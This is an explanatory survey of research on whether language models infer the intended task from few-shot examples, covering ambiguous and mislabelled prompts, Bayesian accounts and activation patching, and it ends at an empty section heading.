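# Causal tests of whether language models infer the intended task from few-shot demonstrations

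## What is the intended task of a few-shot prompt, and why can a right answer hide a wrong reading?

Few-shot prompting is a way of giving a task to a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, by showing it solved examples. The prompt lists a few inputs with their outputs and ends on an input that has none:

```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Kenya →
```

A model that continues with "Nairobi" has answered correctly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model GPT-3, defined the few-shot setting as K solved examples followed by one unsolved input, with no change to the model's weights. K was usually between 10 and 100, the most that fit in GPT-3's input. Researchers call the solved examples demonstrations and the unsolved input the query.

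This prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. "Name the largest city" also fits both examples and also gives Nairobi, so the right answer doesn't show which task the model inferred. The two tasks would give different answers only for a country such as Australia, whose capital is Canberra but whose largest city is Sydney. Researchers try to settle such cases by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and measuring how the output changes. For this to work, they first have to define "the task".

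*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a mapping g from inputs to outputs. A prompt consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) with yᵢ = g(xᵢ), followed by a query xₙ₊₁ whose correct answer is g(xₙ₊₁). The examples specify the mapping only at their n inputs. The intended task is the mapping the prompt's designer meant the examples to convey, and a rival task is a different mapping that fits some or all of them.

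### Two tasks behind the same examples

Take four short reviews, invented for the purpose:

```
I loved every minute of it! → 1
The soup was cold and the bread was stale. → 0
What a wonderful evening! → 1
The plot made no sense. → 0
```

The label could stand for sentiment (1 for a good review, 0 for a bad one) or for whether the sentence ends in an exclamation mark. The two tasks give different labels for some queries and the same label for others.

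| Query | Answer under the sentiment task | Answer under the exclamation-mark task |
|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb! | 1 | 1 |
| The waiter shouted at us! | 0 | 1 |
| A quiet, beautiful film. | 1 | 0 |

Even if a model answered a thousand queries like the one about the acting correctly, we couldn't tell from those answers which rule it was following.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which of two features a model follows when the demonstrations fit both. They chose 16 examples in which two yes-or-no features of the text, h₁ and h₂, both agreed with the label. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts where h₁ and h₂ disagreed, and counted how often its answer matched each. When the features were sentiment and final punctuation, the original GPT-3 followed sentiment on 98.3% of the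 test texts, and a version tuned to follow instructions did so on 99.1%. A designer who had meant the punctuation task would have received wrong answers on nearly all of these texts, but a test on texts where the two features agree would not have revealed the problem.

Models do not always follow the reading people would find natural. Si and colleagues also used pairs of sentences whose labels fitted both a logical relation (does the first sentence entail the second?) and the genre of the text. On test cases where the two features pointed to different labels, the original GPT-3 followed genre 88.5% of the time, against 34.1% for the instruction-tuned version. The scores for the two features always add up to 100%, so a score near 50% could mean that the model is split between them, is following some third rule, or is guessing.

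People also bring preferences to such prompts. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) showed participants two labelled sentences, one per class, that differed in two features, and didn't tell them which feature mattered. Participants mostly scored about 50%, as they should when the examples fit either feature. But they scored 100% when the intended feature was negation ("may" against "may not"), although the examples didn't single it out either. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people, in which case participants scored perfectly because the feature they noticed happened to be the intended one. The researchers also distinguish this ambiguity about the task from an ambiguous input. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task of finding whom "her" refers to is clear, but the sentence lacks the information to do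 it.

More examples usually make the intended task clearer. *Instruction Induction* (2022) gives the case of "The coffee is too hot" with the output "The, too, hot", which fits both "list the words containing a T" and "list the three-letter words". In its set of tasks, five demonstrations were typically enough to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a rival feature varies independently of the intended one. The first example fits both features under some choice of labels, and each later example has an even chance of ruling out the rival. The rival therefore survives n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or one in sixteen for five. In the review prompt, however, the features go together in every line, so a hundred more reviews of the same sort would not rule out the rival.

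### Ambiguous, mixed and mislabelled prompts

The review prompt is underspecified, because no example in it distinguishes the intended task from a rival task. Other prompts have different flaws, and whether a reader could still recover the intended task from them depends on how "intended" is defined. The intended task could be the one the designer had in mind, the mapping that most of the examples follow, or the simplest mapping that fits all of them. The table applies these three definitions to prompts whose designer had sentiment in mind.

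| Prompt | Illustration | Can a reader recover the intended task from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples alongside separating ones | The four reviews, plus "The waiter shouted at us! → 0" | Yes, by every standard: of the two candidates, only sentiment fits all five lines |
| Underspecified prompt | The four reviews alone | No. Both tasks fit every line, and the designer's purpose lies outside the prompt |
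| Two tasks mixed | Some separating reviews labelled by sentiment, others by punctuation | By majority, if sentiment has more of the separating lines; an even split leaves a tie |
| Random labels throughout | A coin toss decides each label | Not from the pairing of inputs and labels; the label words may still hint at it |
| Permuted labels | Every good review labelled "negative", every bad one "positive" | Majority and simplicity both pick the swapped task, which is not what the designer meant |
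| One corrupted example | Fifteen correct labels and one wrong | Yes, by majority; a rule forced to fit all sixteen lines would be a different one |

An ambiguous example is correct for the intended task but also fits another task. If the intended task is to put verbs into the past tense, "put → put" is correct, but it also fits "copy the word". "Go → went" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one. The intended task is still identifiable because copying fails on a third of the examples.

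Simplicity is a less reliable guide to how a model will read a prompt than it seems, because how simple a task is depends on the person or model fitting the examples. Checking for an exclamation mark takes one line of code, while judging sentiment takes a great deal of knowledge about language, yet GPT-3 showed a strong bias toward sentiment.

A mislabelled example has an output that is wrong under the intended task but can be right under a rival task. "The waiter shouted at us! → 1" is wrong if the task is sentiment, but if the task is punctuation, it is correct and helps distinguish the two. With permuted labels, if the designer deliberately reversed "negative" and "positive" as a code, no label is wrong. If the labels were 0 and 1 instead, a reader would have no convention to suspect the designer of breaking. Random labels follow no such rule, but they still show what the inputs look like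 and which outputs are allowed. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, rely on this to remove the task from a prompt by keeping the inputs and shuffling the outputs among them.

Probability theory brings these cases under one rule. Let S be the sentiment task, E the exclamation-mark task and D the examples. Then

P(S | D) / P(E | D) = [P(D | S) / P(D | E)] × [P(S) / P(E)].

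The last factor is the reader's prior preference. Suppose each label has a 5% chance of being wrong. An example that fits only S then multiplies the odds in favour of S by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and one that fits only E divides them by 19. An ambiguous example doesn't change the odds. An underspecified prompt therefore leaves the prior preference unchanged, and two good separating examples outweigh one corrupted one.

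An ideal predictor would consider every task that still fits the demonstrations and weight each by its probability. Actual models only approximate this. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, trained small models on artificial sequences for which they could compute the ideal prediction exactly. The models matched the ideal at the very start of a sequence, then differed from it most a little later, while many sources of the sequence were still possible. The error shrank as the sequences grew longer. This early peak in error appeared at all four model sizes.

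### The parts of a transformer that carry the task

The language models in this research are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer l, leaving out some rescaling, as

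hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ),

where hₗ is the stream after the layer and h′ₗ is the stream between the two additions. The stream at any depth is thus the token's starting vector plus everything that the components have written so far, which is why a researcher can take out or replace one component's share. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score for each possible next token.

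The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions through several attention heads per layer. Each head computes a query vector, a key and a value from the stream at every position. (The query vector is unrelated to the query that ends the prompt.) The head compares the query vector at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. These weights set how much each position's value contributes to the sum that the head writes into the current stream.

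In the review prompt, the model produces its answer at the final arrow. Only attention can move information there from the four examples, so whatever the model has learned about the task from them must pass through some of its attention heads.

One well-studied kind of attention head is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the attended token's score as the next output. To do this, it relies on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Marta Kowalski" and later "Marta" again. The earlier head has already stored, at the position of "Kowalski", the information that "Marta" came before it. At the second "Marta", the induction head's query vector matches that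 information, and the head copies "Kowalski".

If the query repeats the input of an earlier example, a model can answer correctly by finding the match and copying its output, without inferring the task. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, the attention heads that do this kind of copying, might account for most learning from context. Their evidence was strong and causal in small attention-only models but mainly correlational in large ones. They measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt instead measured few-shot accuracy in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, and disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average. They found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on a different group, the function-vector heads, whose outputs together encode the task. When they left intact the heads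 that scored high as both types, disabling the remaining induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

### Readable, used, intended

Suppose a researcher finds activations that differ between sentiment prompts and punctuation prompts. To conclude that the model has inferred the task, the researcher would need to show three separate things: that task information can be read from the activations, that the model uses it to answer, and that the task is the one the designer meant.

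Researchers test whether a property can be read from a model's activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it. Barez and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments that deleted what a probe had found and observed the model's behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the behaviour depends on the information. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a probe could read the count well from final-layer activations, although replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. Replacing middle-layer activations flipped the answer, though probes recovered little from them. A deletion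 that has no effect doesn't prove that the information is unused, since the model may also hold it elsewhere.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a random walk over a hidden grid with an arbitrary word on each square. The models' activations came to mirror the grid's layout. The models then saw pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, their accuracy was about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates, so difficulty with the rule cannot fully explain the lower score. Lepori and colleagues call such information inert, meaning that it is present in the model but plays no causal role in the answer.

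In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 complete worked cases before the same kind of problem, each case with its own assignment of words to squares. Accuracy rose, but a probe decoded the layout no better. Dependence on the layout increased, as shown by erasing it from the activations. This did more damage, relative to erasing a random part of the same size, when the prompt contained worked cases than when it had none. The random comparison rules out general damage as the explanation, but not the loss of other information useful for the task.

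Evidence that a model uses a feature does not show that the designer intended it to. A probe at the final arrow of the review prompt might decode both the query's sentiment and its last punctuation mark. If erasing the sentiment changed the answer and erasing the punctuation did not, that would be good evidence that the model answers by sentiment. If the designer meant punctuation, the model would be doing the wrong task, but it would still label "The acting was superb!" correctly because both rules give the same answer.

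## What can be learned by changing only the examples?

Researchers can test a model without looking inside it by changing the examples in its prompt and comparing the answers. If wrong labels don't change the answers, the model probably isn't relying on how the examples pair inputs with outputs, whereas if swapping the labels reverses the answers, it is relying on that pairing. Most experiments of this kind date from 2021 to 2023 and used models far weaker than those of 2026, so their numerical results are outdated, but later researchers have kept their designs.

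### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced every label in a prompt with one drawn at random from the allowed labels. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. They used each model with both a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable. In nearly all twelve combinations of model and method, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels. In follow-up tests on two of the models, even prompts with only wrong labels did better than prompts with no examples.

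Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. Examples that did not pair inputs with labels helped little or not at all. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed the models what kind of text to expect, which labels to choose from and how to lay out an answer, and that the models had already learned how to match inputs to labels during pretraining, when they were trained to predict large amounts of text. If so, a model that labels "The acting was superb!" positive after 16 correctly labelled examples might do the same after 16 randomly labelled ones.

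These averages hid large differences between datasets. Min and colleagues themselves reported a loss of nearly 14 points for the model GPT-J on a set of financial texts. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) looked at the datasets one by one and found a much larger case: on a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J scored up to 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. The paper fits a straight line to each dataset,

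y = β₀ + β₁s,

where y is accuracy and s is the percentage of examples with correct labels. The slope β₁ is the model's sensitivity to wrong labels. Over 17 datasets the overall figure was 0.309. In a two-class task, coin-toss labels leave about half the examples correct, so a slope of 0.309 means a loss of about 15 points. For single datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

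A flat line does not prove that a model ignores the labels. Sensitivity was below 0.1 mostly on tasks where the model did little better than chance with correct labels, so corrupting them could hardly lower its accuracy. A steep line can also mislead when one class is much more common than the other, because corrupting the labels then changes how often each label word appears in the prompt, and models tend to repeat frequent labels. When *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* balanced the classes in the examples, sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for another, so the pairing of inputs with labels also mattered.

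### Permuted labels

Permuted labels, unlike random ones, follow a rule, but the rule conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the label words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) swapped a growing share of the labels in two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class, and scored the answers by the original labels. With all labels swapped, a model unaffected by the change would keep its score, while one that followed it perfectly would fall from, for example, 80% to 20%.

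With every label swapped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. Small models' accuracy barely changed. The original GPT-3 fell to about chance but not clearly below it, which suggests that the swapped labels weakened its usual reading of the labels without replacing it. Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override the meaning of label words as they get larger, though training matters as well. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned versions, at the same sizes, never fell below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that other models of the period usually performed significantly worse with permuted labels than with standard ones, even with the most examples tested.

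More recent tests of small models support the same conclusion. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. On movie reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight with swapped labels. It therefore gave the swapped answer 52.6% of the time, which is close to chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this figure is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, which is impossible.

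The design may also understate what these models can do. Each prompt opened with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which contradicts the permuted examples. Prompts also contained at most eight examples, whereas Wei and colleagues used 32 for a two-class task. The effect was still growing, since one permuted example lowered accuracy on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. On a dataset of paired questions, however, eight permuted examples raised accuracy measured against the true labels from 40.6% with no examples to 71.6%. As in Min and colleagues' experiments, the examples helped even though their labels were wrong.

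*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reached a more favourable result. Its tests included models that replace some or all attention with a running summary of the text. On tasks that depend on understanding a passage, all the models, including some with little more than a billion parameters, gave the swapped labels more often as the number of examples grew. The two findings are compatible, because improvement is a weaker result than reversal. A model that gives the swapped label 10% of the time without examples and 50% of the time with them has gained 40 points but is still at chance.

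*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reports a related test on a larger recent model, Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. The model was given sums written with the wrong sign, such as "120 × 305 → 425". The researchers tracked the probability of each correct digit in the answer to one fixed query as the number of examples rose from 1 to 50. When every example used the multiplication sign, the probability of the sum recovered as examples accumulated. When the wrong sign varied from one example to the next, the probability stayed low and unstable. A single query is thin evidence, but the result suggests that the model can set aside a symbol's usual meaning if the examples do so consistently.

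### Recognising a known task or learning a new mapping

Random and permuted labels gave such different results partly because examples can help in two ways. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call them task recognition and task learning. In recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and labels it sees, then answers from what it learned in pretraining. How the prompt pairs inputs with labels makes no difference:

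P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

In task learning, the model gets the mapping from the pairs themselves.

To measure recognition and learning separately, Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. Prompts with random labels allow only recognition. Prompts with abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, and no description of the task require learning. Prompts with correct, meaningful labels allow both. Because even "0" has some association with "negative", the researchers randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for each test case.

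Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for the smallest models. With only eight examples, a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points. But neither larger models nor more examples raised accuracy with random labels much. Accuracy with abstract labels started lower but rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the normal ones. When Wei and colleagues used the labels "foo" and "bar", large models similarly lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. Instruction tuning improved performance on these labels but made PaLM worse at following permuted labels.

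A model that works out that 1 means a good review has learned what the symbol stands for, but it may already have known the difference between good and bad reviews. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might match the pattern in the examples to a concept from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition. There is some evidence, however, that the two abilities are distinct. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they compete during pretraining, and later researchers linked them to different attention heads.

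### Examples as evidence for a task already learned

An earlier theory treats all few-shot prompting as recognition. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one topic and form. To predict its next word well, a model has to infer this hidden "concept" from the words so far. Given a few-shot prompt, it does the same, and the concept it infers is the task. The prediction averages over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

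p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

If only two tasks are possible, the integral becomes a sum of two terms. Take the four ambiguous reviews again, with the same 5% chance of a wrong label, and suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that such labels mean sentiment. The reviews leave that figure unchanged. For "The waiter shouted at us!", which is 0 only under the sentiment task, the probability of the answer 0 is

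0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

Now suppose the designer meant the punctuation task and adds "A quiet, beautiful film. → 0", which fits only that task. As before, the example divides the odds for sentiment by 19, from 9 to about 0.47. A second such example divides them by 19 again.

| Examples that fit only punctuation | Probability of the sentiment task | Probability of the punctuation task | Probability of answering 0 |
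|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

After n examples, the weight of a rival concept θ relative to the intended one is its prior relative weight times exp(n·rₙ(θ)). Here rₙ(θ) is the average, over the examples, of the log of the ratio between how well the rival fits and how well the intended concept fits. If rₙ settles at a negative value, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially with n. If the examples are ambiguous, so that both concepts fit them equally well, rₙ is zero and the relative weight doesn't change.

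Few-shot prompts don't look like ordinary documents, which complicates the proof. A biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas a prompt jumps from one person's nationality ("German") to the next person's name ("Mahatma Gandhi"). Xie and colleagues proved that the model still selects the right concept if, over the length of an example, the concepts differ by more than the error these jumps introduce. Their proof assumes that simple random processes generated the pretraining text, that the model fits this text perfectly, and that the intended task is among the concepts in pretraining.

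The theory accounts for much of the evidence from changed labels. Movie reviews followed by "positive" and "negative" suggest a sentiment task however the reviews and labels are paired, so random labels do limited harm. A task in which "negative" means good is rare in ordinary text, so it starts with a low probability and needs many examples. But nobody has a list of the concepts a large model acquired in pretraining. If a model learns to use "foo" and "bar" as labels, a defender of the theory can say that pretraining included a general concept of arbitrary codes, which makes the theory hard to refute from the model's answers alone. Trained models also do not carry out the ideal calculation exactly, as Gagnon and colleagues found for ambiguous contexts.

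### Steering a model towards the less natural reading

In the two-task calculation, a couple of good examples overcome a strong preference. Si and colleagues' experiments on underspecified prompts show that real models' preferences can be much harder to change. Si and colleagues first measured which of two features GPT-3 followed when both fit the labels, then tried to make it follow the other with four separate changes to the prompt: replacing half of the 16 examples with separating ones, using label words that name the intended feature, adding an instruction, and adding a sentence to each example explaining its label. The table gives the percentage of test texts on which text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature when the rival feature was sentiment.

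| Intended feature | No hint | Separating examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (movie or restaurant review) | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
| Length | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |

Three of the four changes made the model switch almost completely to the source of the review, but none did the same for punctuation. Even when instructed to tell whether the review ended in an exclamation mark or a period, the model followed sentiment about 85% of the time. Explanations brought it to an even split between sentiment and punctuation. The original GPT-3 responded differently. Separating examples raised its use of punctuation from 1.7% to 26.9%, but the instruction left it at 2.0%.

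The result for separating examples is hard to reconcile with the simple Bayesian calculation, in which eight examples that fit only punctuation should multiply the odds in its favour by 19⁸, or about 17 billion. Perhaps text-davinci-002 had an even stronger preference for sentiment, treated labels as far less reliable than 95%, or hardly had final punctuation among its candidate rules. Si and colleagues suggest something similar to the last explanation for features such as word overlap between two sentences, which may be harder for models to recognise. We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right. The results also come from models from 2022 and earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

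### Ambiguous and identifying examples in newer models

Tong and colleagues studied this question in two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters. In one task the model had to name the sport assigned to a country, and in the other a person linked to a company, such as its founder. For each task they made two pools of ten examples. The "identifying" pool pointed strongly to one rule, for instance by pairing countries with distinctive national sports. The examples in the "ambiguous" pool were also correct but fitted several rules. Both pools were tested with the same questions, and the figures below are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs.

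| Task | Examples in prompt | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 2 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 26.5 | 42.1 |
| Sport | 4 | 15.1 | 41.0 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| Sport | 8 | 16.4 | 55.9 | 20.2 | 60.2 |
| Person | 2 | 73.5 | 90.8 | 71.3 | 94.0 |
| Person | 4 | 77.5 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 93.1 |
| Person | 8 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 64.8 | 84.5 |

The models did better with identifying examples than with ambiguous ones in every comparison. With eight ambiguous examples, the larger model was hardly better than the smaller at the sports task. The gap between identifying and ambiguous examples grew with the number of examples only on the sports task, although Tong and colleagues write that it generally grows. On the other task, the gap stayed at about 17 points for the smaller model and shrank slightly for the larger.

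Tong and colleagues counted only whether an answer was correct, so the lower scores do not show that the models followed a rival rule. Si and colleagues' design would have checked whether the wrong answers were right under another rule, such as "name the country's most popular sport". The pools also contain different countries and sports, so the identifying examples may have helped for other reasons, for example by showing the kind of sport the test expected.

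A second experiment by Tong and colleagues removes these doubts by using artificial tasks. The rule was addition, subtraction or multiplication, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, but 242 of the 289 possible inputs separate them by giving three different answers. The researchers trained small transformers to infer the rule and varied the share of separating inputs among the examples. When all the examples were separating, the average error in identifying the task fell from 50% after one example to 0.3% after 64. When only a quarter were, it fell from 66% to 4.8%, whereas an ideal Bayesian reader would have reached about one in a hundred million. The trained models therefore used the separating examples, but far less efficiently than they could have.

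### What the answers leave open

Test inputs on which two rules disagree can show which rule a model's answers follow, but not how the model arrived at them. Even the first use depends on the researchers having thought of the right rival rule. Suppose a model labels reviews by sentiment whenever sentiment and punctuation point to different labels. At least three processes could produce these answers. The model may have inferred the sentiment task from the examples and applied it to the query. It may have compared the query with each example and copied the label of the most similar one, without representing a task. Or it may have worked out an answer under both rules and dropped the punctuation answer in a late layer.

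Failures are equally hard to interpret. A model that scores 47% on permuted labels may have missed the swapped rule, or it may have represented the rule while the ordinary meaning of "positive" cancelled its effect on the output. Changing an example doesn't distinguish these cases, because it can alter the model's computation at every later position in the prompt. To distinguish them, researchers must keep the prompt fixed and change selected activations inside the model.

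## How does activation patching test which task a model has inferred?

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The second run's prompt stays the same, so any change in its answer must come from the copied activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

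### The procedure step by step

This example uses the review prompt again, now with two lines that fit only one of the rules. The table shows the same four reviews with three sets of labels.

| Review | Sentiment labels | Punctuation labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb! | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The waiter ignored us! | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A quiet, beautiful film. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The soup was cold. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
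| Query: The waiter shouted at us! | ? | ? | ? |

Suppose a researcher wants to find out where the model holds the information that the task is sentiment. The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt with sentiment labels and save its activations. This is the donor run.
2. Run it on the prompt with shuffled labels and record the output. This is the recipient run.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one chosen site with the one saved from the donor. The later layers continue from the altered state.

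*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls the run on the intact prompt "clean", the run on the altered prompt "corrupted" and the run with the replacement "patched".

The patched site can be the whole residual stream at one token and layer, or a smaller part, such as the output of one attention head. In a few-shot prompt, the token is usually the final arrow. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) also patched the answer tokens of the demonstrations, copying their states from a normal prompt into one with random answers. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller parts once an effect appears. Each site needs its own patched run, so testing GPT-J's 448 attention heads one at a time takes 448 runs per prompt.

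The last choice is what to measure. The model's score for a possible next token is called a logit. The query "The waiter shouted at us!" should get 0 under the sentiment task and 1 under the punctuation task, so a suitable measure is the logit difference

LD = logit(0) − logit(1),

which is positive when the model leans towards the sentiment answer. Suppose the clean run gives +3, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run +2. The normalised recovery is the share of the lost difference that the patch brings back:

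R = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75.

Recovery is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean behaviour. It can fall short of 1 even if the patched site encodes the whole task, because later layers can still use information from the shuffled examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, measured probabilities instead of logits, and took as their donor activation the average of a head's output over many clean prompts for the same task. If ā is this average for head a, p̃ a prompt with shuffled labels and y the correct answer to its query, the head's causal indirect effect is

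CIE(a | p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a replaced by ā) − P(y | p̃).

In the review example, if 0 and 1 were the only possible outputs, logit differences of −1 and +2 would mean probabilities of 0.27 and 0.88 for the answer 0, and so an indirect effect of 0.61. The average indirect effect is the mean over the shuffled prompts P̃ₜ of each task t, and then over the set of tasks T:

AIE(a) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σ CIE(a | p̃), where the inner sum runs over the prompts p̃ in P̃ₜ.

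Heads with a high average effect help the model with many tasks. A head that matters for only one task can have a low average effect, so a researcher studying one pair of rival tasks should also look at the effects on each task separately.

The choice of scale changes the result. The patch in the example recovers 0.90 of the loss on the probability scale but 0.75 on the logit scale, because probabilities flatten out as they approach 1. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, since the same addition to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

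### From a known task to a doubtful one

In the example, the researcher knew the donor's task, so a recovery of 0.75 shows that the site carries information that depends on the sentiment labels. It doesn't show which task the model infers from an underspecified prompt, such as the four reviews whose labels fit both sentiment and punctuation. To test that, the researcher uses the underspecified prompt as the donor and copies its activation into a neutral recipient whose query has different answers under the two tasks.

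To interpret the result, we need reference values from donors whose task is known. Suppose the unpatched recipient gives a value of −1, patching from a donor with sentiment labels changes it to +2, and patching from a donor with punctuation labels changes it to −3. The table shows how to interpret the value after patching the same site from the donor whose task is in doubt.

| Logit difference with the doubtful donor | Intended task (sentiment) | Rival task (punctuation) |
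|---|---|---|
| About +2 | Installed about as strongly as by clear sentiment examples | No sign of it at this site |
| About +0.5 | Installed weakly, or stronger than a competing rival | Possibly present as the weaker of the two |
| About −1 | Absent, held at another site, or cancelled by the rival | Absent, held at another site, or cancelled by the intended task |
| About −3 | No sign of it at this site | Installed, even if the model answers correctly wherever the two rules agree |
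| About +2, but only because the logit of 1 fell | Not shown, since the patch did not raise the sentiment answer | Possibly suppressed, or the patch caused general damage |
| Any value, but a token other than 0 or 1 wins | Not shown | Not shown; the model may be doing a third task |

A result of −1 is the hardest to interpret. Queries on which the rules agree can help, because two tasks that cancel each other on "The waiter shouted at us!" should reinforce each other on "What a lovely surprise!", where the answer is 1 under both rules. If the patch doesn't shift the answer to that query either, the site probably carries neither task.

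Experiments with known rules show that a copied activation can determine how a model answers a query that fits two tasks. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) used patterns of three arbitrary words in which the last word repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). A bare query such as "river ^ stone ^" fits both rules. Without examples, the small model Gemma 2-2B gave the ABA answer 1% of the time and the ABB answer 7.5% of the time. Wessel then copied the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads from prompts with ten examples into its processing of the bare query. When the examples followed the ABA rule, the model gave the ABA answer 56% of the time, and when they followed ABB, it gave the ABB answer 72.5% of the time. Copying the outputs of 16 random heads from outside this group left both rates close to their no-example levels.

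Researchers can also use known tasks to choose which layer to patch. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) did this with tasks such as copying the first item in a bare query of the form "op1@op2=". It took a vector from each layer of a model that had seen 60 examples of a task, patched it into the bare query at the same layer, and kept the layer at which the model did the task most accurately. A researcher could choose the layer this way before patching from a prompt for which the inferred task is uncertain.

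The test is harder to pass when the recipient prompt has its own examples, because the copied activation has to override them. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model examples of one task and patched in an activation from a prompt for another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the activation came from a prompt for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, which involved letters and lists, it performed the patched-in task 77% and 78% of the time.

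### Why the donor and the recipient need different queries

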